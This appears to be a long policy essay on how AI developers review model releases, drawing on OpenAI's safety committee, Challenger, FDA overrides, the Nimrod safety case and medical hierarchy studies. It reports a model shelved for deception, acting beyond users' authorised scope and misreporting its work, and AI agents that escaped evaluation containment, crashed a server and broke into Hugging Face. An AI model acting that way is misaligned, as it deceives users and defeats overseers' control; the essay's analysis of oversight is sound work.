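The directors' other duties may make them reluctant to act. In early September 2026, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A director might approve a revenue plan that depends on a launch, then have to judge that launch without considering revenue. Not For Private Gain also noted that two recent additions to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

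The group found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it has hired people for grant-making and general operations. The committee may have help that OpenAI has not disclosed. If it doesn't, a few part-time directors must judge some of the world's most complicated software mainly from what the company's managers give them. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the number of staff and the committee's budget.

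The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more information had held up releases on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback. This is the chair's own account, and OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. It is also unclear whether the company accepted the delays because it respects the committee or because they caused it little inconvenience.

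The committee gained an independent member in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation also appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can hear its directors' discussions without sharing their responsibility for its profits. This arrangement also appears to satisfy a term of the restructuring that required a second Foundation-only director within a year.

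Christiano seems unlikely to approve launches without scrutiny. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. The committee is still hard to assess by that standard, because OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", which determines when the committee's approval is needed, and it's not known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier containment failures that led up to the Hugging Face break-in.

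The committee also depends on staff being willing to speak. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the company's handling of their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in the dispute, but if they are right, fewer objections will reach anyone with the power to act on them.

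### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported for TheWrap, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

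*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain told the Wall Street Journal the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. She said it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work to users. The company made the announcement the day before its annual developer conference, which must have been inconvenient.

The public knows that OpenAI cancelled the launch, roughly what the tests found and which executive explained the decision, but not who made it. Leadership may have accepted advice from the Safety Advisory Group not to release, or reached that conclusion itself. The board committee may also have insisted. The cancellation was not one of the two delays in Kolter's testimony, which he gave months earlier.

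It is also unclear which rule applied. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for three kinds of risk, and deception is not one of them. But shelving the model is consistent with OpenAI's promise, made after the sycophancy episode, to block launches over deception.

The case shows that poor safety results can stop a major launch at OpenAI, but not that a reviewer can stop one the chief executive still wants. After the Hugging Face break-in, releasing a more deceptive model might have been bad for business too, so Altman may have needed little persuading.

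Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. Changing the internal rules cannot meet that objection, because even a board-level veto leaves the public relying on directors it did not choose.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided jointly whether to go ahead. If both had to agree, the officer had a veto in practice, but using it meant refusing the chief executive directly. Before going ahead, the two had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. That gave the directors a chance to intervene, but the policy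 did not require their approval. Anthropic later dropped its commitment to pause, which probably leaves the officer with less to enforce.

Under the February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a critical capability level could go on general release only after a governance body had found its safety case adequate. This put the burden of proof on the sponsor, since the governance body could stop the release by withholding approval. On paper, this is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, in which leadership can proceed without the reviewers' approval. But the members of such bodies are senior figures at the company, and the framework did not specify who could overrule them.

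### Who has to prove what

The effect of a reviewer's objection also depends on which side has the burden of proof. When the evidence is thin, that side usually loses. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, the burden shifted from one side to the other during a single teleconference.

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, letting hot gas through. They wanted to wait until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the temperature on the coldest launch so far. After that launch, engineers had found signs that gas had leaked past the seals.

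One NASA manager said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The NASA managers also had a scientific point, since gas had leaked on a much warmer launch, at 75°F. Thiokol asked for a break to talk privately. During the break, a senior Thiokol manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave way, and Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

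Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund said that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, and that he realised only days later that this had been reversed. The managers had made the change without announcing a new rule, by asking hard questions of only one side.

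The engineers couldn't have met that standard. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) used data from the 23 earlier flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 13% or more at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. A 13% chance is far from proof, but hardly anyone would accept that risk to seven people when waiting for warmer weather would remove most of it. Much of the evidence came from the flights whose O-rings had returned undamaged, which the teleconference had largely ignored. All of those flights had launched at 66°F or above.

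In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal because earlier flights had survived it. She disputed the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Her account makes the burden of proof more important, because people who have grown used to a risk will sincerely believe that the person objecting must justify the objection.

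OpenAI's written rules mostly put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. The Safety Advisory Group should recommend deployment only if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. The safety documentation OpenAI now wants for frontier training runs also places the burden on those who want to proceed.

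The company's staff had done the opposite a few months before. On 27 June, responders at OpenAI linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. The danger is much easier to see in hindsight, but the default was to continue unless somebody showed a reason to stop.

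### A triage model due on Monday

Demanding proof of danger is a mistake even if everyone is honest and cares only about the total cost. Suppose a hospital executive wants to launch a triage model, which ranks emergency patients by urgency, on Monday, but the reviewers want to wait. Delay would cost $200,000 and remove a risk of $10 million in harm to patients.

If *p* is the chance that the harm occurs, launching on Monday has an expected cost of *p* × $10 million. Delay is better when this exceeds $200,000, which happens when *p* is above 2%.

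| Chance of harm | Expected harm if the model goes live on Monday | Gain from waiting, after the $200,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| 2% | $200,000 | $0 |
| 10% | $1 million | $800,000 |
| 40% | $4 million | $3.8 million |

If reviewers had to show that harm was more likely than not, the hospital would launch the model in every row. At a 40% chance of harm, it would accept an expected $4 million of harm to save $200,000. An executive who demanded proof beyond doubt, as Boisjoly felt NASA's managers had, would launch even at 90%.

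The executive may also do a different calculation, because patients suffer most of the harm while the department pays for the delay. If the hospital expected legal claims to cost it only $2 million of the $10 million, delay would be worthwhile for the hospital only if the chance of harm were above 10%. The reviewers should use the full $10 million. They should also count the harm that delay does to patients who would benefit from having the model sooner. If slower triage would cause $100,000 of harm, the total cost of delay would be $300,000 and the break-even chance would rise to 3%.

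In practice a delay rarely removes the whole risk, because it usually just allows time for a test, which may be wrong. Suppose the test catches 84% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones, the same rates as the reviewer with a threshold of 1, and that each flag leads to a further $200,000 delay that fixes any problem. Delay is then worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 2.8%, which is still far below what people would call proof.

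The reviewers can use the same calculation to decide when to stop testing. If they initially put the chance of harm at 10%, the first test was well worth running. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2.1%, too low to justify a second test of the same quality. A reviewer who insists on a second test should have to explain what the first one missed.

The numbers are more extreme for frontier models. If a delay cost $200 million and would prevent $200 billion in harm, it would be worth it whenever the chance of that harm was above 0.1%. No current test can measure a chance that small, so reviewers and sponsors will often disagree about it by a factor of ten, with no way to settle the question. If the reviewers have to prove their case, they will lose nearly every such argument, so the sponsor should have to show that the model is safe enough, for example with a safety case.

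### Overruling reviewers on the record

Reviewers can be wrong, so someone will still have to overrule them sometimes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) overruled its reviewers with unusual openness in September 2016, when it approved eteplirsen, a drug for boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease.

The main trial had only 12 patients. In a later study, the drug raised the level of dystrophin, a muscle protein that these boys lack, from 0.16% of normal to 0.44%. The FDA's reviewers did not think this was enough to predict that the drug would help. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, thought it was. She argued for flexibility when a disease is rare and deadly, and overruled the reviewers. Ellis Unger, a senior official who sided with the reviewers, appealed, but the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock.

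The FDA published the memos. In his, Unger called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo". The documents also recorded Woodcock's concern that Sarepta, the manufacturer, needed capital to continue its research. Critics objected to this because it had no bearing on whether the drug worked, but they could do so only because the FDA had written down the reasons for the override. In the case of Bard, outsiders still don't know who overrode Google's reviewers, or why.

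The approval required Sarepta to run another trial to confirm the drug's benefit. That trial fell years behind its original 2021 deadline while the company kept selling the drug. A condition on an approval has little effect if missing it has no consequences.

In later disputes at the FDA, a senior official was more cautious than the reviewers. In May 2025 the reviewers supported new Covid-19 vaccines from Novavax and Moderna for everyone aged 12 and over. Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's vaccine centre, limited both to people aged 65 and over and to younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk. He gave his reasons in memos that the agency released that summer. In February 2026 the centre refused to review Moderna's application for a new flu vaccine. Press reports said Prasad had overruled staff who were ready to review it, and the agency reversed the refusal about a week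 later. Officials who override reviewers in order to be more cautious should also have to explain why.

An AI company has more reason than the FDA to demand a full record, because FDA officials don't own shares in the companies whose drugs they approve. Here is how the hospital might fill one in if its chief medical officer decided to go ahead on Monday after all.

| Entry | What the hospital writes |
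|---|---|
| Who decided | The chief medical officer, by name. She does not run the emergency department and gains nothing from the launch. The head of emergency medicine asked for the override. |
| The objection, in the reviewers' own words | "This model is not ready. We put the chance of serious harm at 10%. It missed sepsis in patients over 65, and nobody has tested the fix." |
| Reasons | "Overcrowding is harming patients now. Nurses will triage everyone over 65 without the model, which removes most of the risk that the reviewers found. I put the rest at 1%." |
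| Conditions | The reviewers check a sample of the model's rankings every day. The vendor's fix must pass their test within 14 days. If it doesn't, the IT department switches the model off on day 15. |
| When the board is told | The chair of the board's quality committee receives this record on Friday and can stop the launch. The full committee discusses it at its next meeting. |

This override would be defensible because the chief medical officer answers the objection directly, and her conditions bring her estimate of the risk below 2%, the level at which delay would be worthwhile. "We have promised the staff a Monday launch" would not answer the objection, and a form like this would make that easy to see.

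The reviewers should write their entry themselves and confirm that nobody has edited it. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that the officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know Thiokol had at first recommended against it. They might have launched anyway, but they had no chance to consider that recommendation.

The board should therefore receive the record before the launch if the reviewers believe severe harm is possible. For lesser risks, a report within a week would be enough. At an AI developer, the same rule should cover decisions to continue training and to let staff use a model, since the Hugging Face break-in happened before any public release. If the matter is too urgent for the directors to read the one-page record in time, the company can pause the run until they have read it. Reviewers who still disagree after an override may need a formal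 way to dissent, but the record at least preserves their objection in their own words.

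## Protecting the time and evidence a review needs

A reviewer can object only to problems she has had the time and access to find. Even a sponsor who can't choose, dismiss or overrule her can largely decide the outcome without mentioning the verdict, either by setting the launch date before testing starts or by controlling which results she sees.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, in the spring of 2024. The company's leaders had already set a launch date in May, and they invited employees to a party for the model before testing had begun, according to a Washington Post investigation. The testers fitted the evaluations into one week, although some employees complained, and one person told the Post that "we basically failed at the process."

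OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners", though it recognised the launch had been stressful for its teams. It had held back some multimedia features to allow more safety work. A member of the preparedness team agreed the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had done dry runs beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

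The team had also agreed with company leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback was probably the best part of the arrangement, because an objection would have led to a somewhat weaker product instead of a cancelled launch. But it could help only if somebody noticed the problem in time, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

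Many employees expected the model to pass, and they may have been right that it posed no catastrophic risk, but a dangerous model would have had the same week of testing. Testers can prepare for questions they already have, but a surprising result usually raises new ones. A reviewer who wants to pursue them after the party invitations have gone out knows that she will disrupt the party.

OpenAI promised to allow more time. In April 2025, however, the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that some testers were getting only days, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is a fair answer for automated tests, but automation doesn't make a laboratory study quicker.

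The release date again seems to have taken priority over testing before the Hugging Face break-in. Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a partial reprint of a New York Times article. The Times saw the messages, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees.

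Since the break-in, OpenAI has been more willing to accept delays. It paused some training in August and began applying its safeguards earlier in training and across more internal testing, according to its *Pacing our model development*. David Robinson, who resigned in October over the company's rush from one launch to the next, thought that frontier developers needed the rigour of a nuclear plant, The News International reported.

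### Drug approvals close to a deadline

GPT-4o is only one case, and nobody can rerun its launch with a longer test. Drug regulation offers many more decisions to compare. Under a 1992 US law, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return aims to finish most reviews by a set deadline. The FDA can meet that deadline by turning a drug down.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the deadlines caused approvals to bunch up in the weeks just before them. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

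Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the finding. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data, reran the analysis and maintained that the main result held. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), which Carpenter wrote with other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

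Even if the pattern is real, it is only suggestive evidence that the deadlines caused the safety problems. Reviewers probably take longer over drugs with ambiguous evidence, and those drugs would be more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause safety problems later.

If deadlines do make reviewers careless, an AI company has more reason to worry than the FDA, because the sponsor of a project often chooses the date. The FDA uses the same timetable for every ordinary application, and no drug company can shorten it to suit its own plans. Investigators of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia also found that schedule pressure had affected NASA's managers.

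Reviewers still need some deadline, or they could block a project by delaying indefinitely. A deadline is reasonable as long as "not yet" is an acceptable verdict and the reviewer says what she still needs to find out and how long it will take.

### How a trial's monitoring committee sees the results

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer may see only what the sponsor's team has chosen to show her. Large clinical trials have a well-developed way to prevent this. In medicine the company that runs a trial is called its sponsor, and it has an obvious interest in the result. A data monitoring committee watches over patients' safety while the trial is under way, usually like this:

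1. Before the trial begins, the company appoints a committee of doctors and at least one statistician, none of whom has a significant financial stake in the drug. A written charter lays down what they will look at and when they should consider stopping the trial.
2. A computer randomly assigns each patient to the drug or to a comparison treatment. In a fully blinded trial, the patients, their doctors and the company don't know who is getting which.
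3. At agreed points, an independent statistician receives the trial data and the code that shows which treatment each patient is getting. She compares the groups and sends the unblinded results only to the committee.
4. The committee first meets in open session. People from the company can attend and discuss matters such as recruitment and missing data, but nobody shows results for the separate groups.
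5. The company's people leave. In closed session, the committee and the statistician examine the deaths and side effects in each group.
6. The committee recommends that the company continue, change or stop the trial. If the trial continues, the company doesn't learn the interim results.

In December 2006 such a committee was monitoring a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug that Pfizer hoped would be one of its most important products. Of about 15,000 patients in the trial, 82 taking torcetrapib with an older drug had died, compared with 51 taking the older drug alone. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer did so at once. The company could have rejected the advice, but it had no opportunity to make the numbers look better before the committee saw them.

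An AI company could copy most of this. Evaluators from outside the project would run the tests and send the results straight to the reviewers. The reviewers would question the engineers in an open session and then deliberate without them. The evaluators could also keep some test questions secret from the project team, so that nobody could train the model to pass them.

The comparison with drug trials is imperfect because a drug company can remain blind to its results for years, whereas engineers watch their model's behaviour every day. Trials also count outcomes defined in advance, but a model may misbehave in a way that no test was designed to count. Reviewers therefore need the raw logs as well as the evaluators' summary. Another well-known weakness of monitoring committees is that the company usually chooses and pays their members.

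Outside assessors can have the same trouble with access. OpenAI invited six evaluators from Apollo Research to spend four months inside the company. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, later complained that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, an assessor with partial access should say prominently which parts she didn't see, because readers will otherwise assume she examined the whole model.

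### The Nimrod safety case

Reviewers often receive their evidence as a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have a history of using safety cases, but the debate about applying them to frontier AI has only just begun. The people who built the system usually write the case because they know the system best. This rightly puts the burden of proof on them, but it also means reviewers start from an argument for approval.

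The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), an independent inquiry led by the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

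The defence company BAE Systems drew up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and another defence company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* notes that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish", even though there had been plenty of time and a reasonable amount of money to do it.

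Haddon-Cave's main explanation was that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that they treated the safety case as a "tick-box" exercise. Haddon-Cave told Oil & Gas UK's Piper 25 conference that outsourcing the work had produced a large amount of paperwork describing the aircraft as safe when "it manifestly was not".

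The paper did contain some warnings. The Review found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and had not told the ministry this when it presented the work as finished. A short list of those hazards on the first page might have been more useful than the rest of the document. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, didn't make up for the omission. According to the Review, its representative supported the work without having read the reports.

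Nobody seems to have had to bully a reviewer, because the authors and their customer already believed the conclusion before the work began. AI developers could easily make the same mistake, because a company that has released ten models without a disaster will tend to assume the eleventh is safe too. That assumption is weaker for AI than it was for the Nimrod, since each new model can do things the previous ones couldn't.

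Some critics blame safety cases in general. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators. Haddon-Cave instead recommended improving them by calling them "risk cases", writing them in-house and keeping them short. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that he had also recommended discouraging the constant use of PowerPoint. AI reviewers should discourage it too, because slides make it easy for a sponsor to leave out a lot of information.

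### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published guidelines in September 2026 on what a safety case for a frontier training run should contain. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each stage. The Nimrod case suggests that aviation safety cases were not always very rigorous.

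Several of the guidelines address failures like those in the Nimrod case. Once the safety case is finished, another member of staff writes a dissent report setting out any flaws in the argument and a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. QinetiQ's representative could support the Nimrod safety case without reading it, but someone who has to write down a safety case's flaws can't easily avoid reading it. The dissent report's writer should come from outside the sponsor's team and have time to run a few tests of their own, or the report may become a formality.

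The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Some of them are likely to be sponsors, but any one of them can veto the training run. The senior leader in charge of the run is also directly responsible for the safety case, and OpenAI wants performance reviews to reflect this.

OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check whether the safety case is valid, and it wants tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do during training, testing and internal use. If staff discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company should immediately begin pausing every affected run. This rule would have been useful in early July, when OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server and the company resumed its tests three days later.

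The company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so it is too early to judge them by results. They also cover training, and the same safeguards would be just as useful before a release.

### Automated review at Meta

Automation could solve the shortage of time, because a machine can review a project in seconds. Until 2025, human reviewers at Meta checked nearly all new features for risks to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of harmful content, and had to approve them before they reached billions of users. Internal documents showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025).

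Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request that review. The sponsor's side therefore supplies the evidence, decides whether a person reviews it, and certifies the result.

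Meta said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents suggested that it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety and risks to young people, which are not low-risk subjects. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly evaluate them on privacy. He had seen self-assessments turn into box-checking. Katie Harbath, who had worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought that companies need more AI to get both speed and quality, with people checking it.

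Little seems to be public about how well these automated assessments have worked since. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) is about moderating what users post, and Meta said that AI already did half of that work. The two plans are easy to confuse because their percentages are similar, but an AI that can recognise a violent video can't necessarily judge whether a new feature will harm teenagers.

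The advantage of an automated reviewer is that it has no career to protect. But someone sets its threshold, the level of risk at which it stops a project or sends it to a person. A sponsor can then pressure the one person who controls the threshold instead of dozens of reviewers.

Managers can also set the threshold without anyone discussing risk, by choosing a target for automation that they might think of as a staffing decision. Suppose that 50 of a company's 1,000 product changes each year are dangerous, and that an automated system scores them as accurately as the reviewer in the threshold model did with full tests. With the threshold at 1, the system would send 193 changes to people and approve eight dangerous ones. If managers decided that people should see only 10% of the changes, the threshold would have to rise to about 1.5, and the system would approve about 15 dangerous ones.

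The review body should therefore control the threshold, the questionnaire and the list of projects that always go to a person. It should log who made each change to them and why. It should also have people review a random sample of the projects the system approved by examining the product itself rather than the team's answers. If the questionnaire doesn't ask whether children will use a feature, the system can't take that into account, however accurate it is otherwise.

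### A four-week review

An AI company could protect its reviewers' time and evidence with four rules.

- **A minimum test period.** Reviewers have at least three weeks to test a model, followed by a week for the review body to read the results and reach a verdict. If the model changes, the three weeks start again.
- **No public date.** Nobody announces a launch date, sells tickets or sends party invitations until the review body has given its verdict. Managers can plan privately around a likely month.
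- **Direct access.** Reviewers can use the model themselves and read the complete logs without asking the project team. They compare a digital fingerprint of the model they tested with that of the model due for release, to confirm that the two are identical.
- **A list of tests not done.** The first page of the report lists each test that somebody proposed but nobody completed, with the reason and the harm it might have revealed.

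The restart rule is the most burdensome of the four. Suppose a company begins testing version A of a model on a Monday and expects a verdict on the Friday of week four. On the Monday of week three, the project team delivers version B, which is better at writing software. The sponsor then has to choose between the two versions.

| Week | If the sponsor keeps version A | If the sponsor switches to version B |
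|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluators run the automated tests on A. Reviewers try the model and read its logs. | The same |
| 2 | Experts try to misuse A. | The same |
| 3 | Evaluators finish the remaining tests and list the ones not done. | The test period starts again, with automated tests on B. |
| 4 | The review body reads the evidence and gives its verdict on Friday. | Experts try to misuse B. |

If the sponsor chooses B, the tests end in week five and the verdict comes on the Friday of week six, two weeks late. Without the rule, she would probably switch to B and keep the original date, leaving only five working days to test it. The rule still lets her launch on time, but only with the version the reviewers have fully tested. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o worked similarly.

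A rough calculation shows when the two extra weeks are worthwhile. Suppose that testers take ten working days on average to find a serious flaw, with the same chance of finding it each day. They would find it within five days about 39% of the time and within 15 days about 78%. If there is a 5% chance that version B has a serious new flaw, the restart reduces the chance of launching with it undetected from 3.0% to 1.1%. The delay is then worthwhile if the flaw would do more than about 50 times as much harm as the delay. A flaw in a model that might help someone attack a power grid would easily meet that threshold, but a flaw in one that recommends films probably would not, so a company could use a shorter test period for less dangerous systems.

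Sponsors will object that the rule punishes them for fixing problems. If reviewers find a flaw in week three and the engineers repair it, the model has changed and the three weeks start again. A sponsor might therefore argue that the flaw is harmless instead of having it repaired. For a narrow repair, the office that assigns reviewers could allow a one-week repeat, in which evaluators rerun all the automated tests and try to break the repair. If any important result changed by more than an amount agreed in advance, the full period would start again. The office should allow only one or two short repeats, because OpenAI's sycophantic update combined several changes that had looked harmless individually.

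OpenAI already accepts part of this principle. It must revise a published safety report if later training changes the model's capabilities, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A revised report is useful to the public, but reviewers need to test the updated model before launch.

Marketing departments will dislike the ban on public dates, but a company can hold a conference without promising to release a particular model there. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its own conference. If a sponsor announces a date anyway, the review body should tell the board and keep to its original timetable.

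A hospital that buys its AI from a vendor has less control, because the vendor may update the model while the hospital is still testing it. The purchase contract should require the vendor to keep the tested version available, give notice of every change and share the logs. Some vendors will refuse to freeze a model they run for hundreds of customers. In that case, the hospital can repeat a short set of its own tests after each update and keep the old procedure ready, so staff can switch the model off if results get worse.

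## Running the review meeting so that junior people speak

A reviewer can spend three weeks testing a model, find something worrying in its logs, and then not mention it at the meeting where the review body decides. She may assume the senior people have already thought of it, or she may have raised it once and got a curt answer. Hospitals have the same problem, and medical researchers have run experiments on it, but nobody seems to have run them on AI reviewers.

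### Authority gradients in medicine

An authority gradient is a difference in rank or standing that makes a junior person less likely to question a senior one. The term comes from aviation, where co-pilots sometimes failed to correct a captain's mistake. Cosby and Croskerry applied it to emergency medicine in a 2004 article on medical error. They pointed out that doctors train and work in a steep hierarchy, yet medical journals had published little about the errors this might cause.

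Junior people can stay silent even when nobody is intimidating. AHRQ WebM&M, a US government publication on patient safety, discusses a medical student who saw a team skip the usual sterile preparation before a procedure on a child. He was new to the setting, assumed that doctors did things differently for children, and told nobody. A new reviewer at an AI company could similarly assume that everyone else knows why a model's logs look odd.

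The death of Elaine Bromiley is one of the best-documented cases. On 29 March 2005, aged 37, she went into a British clinic for routine sinus surgery. Once she was under anaesthetic, the doctors could not get enough air into her lungs. Her blood oxygen saturation, normally above 95%, fell to 40% and stayed at or below that level for about 20 minutes, while two consultant anaesthetists and a surgeon kept trying to pass a tube down her throat. She died on 11 April.

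Harmer (2005), in *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley*, found that the doctors had not followed the guidelines for this emergency. They should have spent less time on the tube and more on other ways of getting oxygen into her, such as cutting an opening into her windpipe, which would have been very easy for a team with their skills. The doctors "appeared to become oblivious to the passing of time". The theatre staff had a tracheostomy set ready for this, and all seemed surprised that nobody used it.

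Her husband, Martin Bromiley, later published a corrected timeline that drew on inquest evidence. According to the timeline, one nurse announced that the tracheostomy set was available, and the doctors ignored her. Another nurse arranged an intensive care bed but cancelled it after seeing how the consultants reacted.

The nurses did speak, but the first offered a piece of equipment, which is much easier to ignore than "You have to stop and open her airway now", and the second withdrew a correct judgment because of a look or a remark. The consultants also failed to listen, and more courage from the nurses might not have changed that. Harmer could not say for certain that a different decision would have saved the patient.

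### What people do when a senior doctor is wrong

In a study published in 1966 by Charles Hofling and his colleagues, a stranger calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 hospital nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. The label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the hospital did not allow orders by telephone. The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stepped in before any patient got one. Of the 22 nurses, 21 began to obey, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*.

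The researchers also described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 of them said they would refuse. Most of the 33 were students at a different hospital who had nothing at stake, so the comparison is rough. Still, a company that asks its reviewers whether they would speak up should not rely much on their answers.

About half of the nurses who obeyed said afterwards they had not noticed the dose was too high. The others assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. The result therefore reflects both obedience and a tendency to stop checking when an order comes from someone who ought to know.

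Rank and Jacobson got a very different result in 1977. Their caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which they also knew, and they could consult colleagues. Only two of 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. Three things had changed at once, so we can't tell which one mattered. Plausibly they all did, since a nurse who knows the drug has grounds for refusing and a colleague can tell her she isn't being silly.

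In a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues, an actor playing a senior doctor gave the wrong drug order to 48 teams treating a simulated child whose heart was failing, and 24 teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow the order when the actor seemed more hierarchical, but the researchers did not deliberately vary this, so it may not be the cause.

*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato et al., 2022) tested whether 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students would challenge an actor playing a senior anaesthetist, who kept failing to get a breathing tube into a mannequin while its condition worsened. Thirty-eight challenged him directly and 21 did not. The actors tended to be dismissive rather than forceful, and the staff running the exercise wondered whether this had made them easier to challenge, so a more forceful senior might have silenced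 more students.

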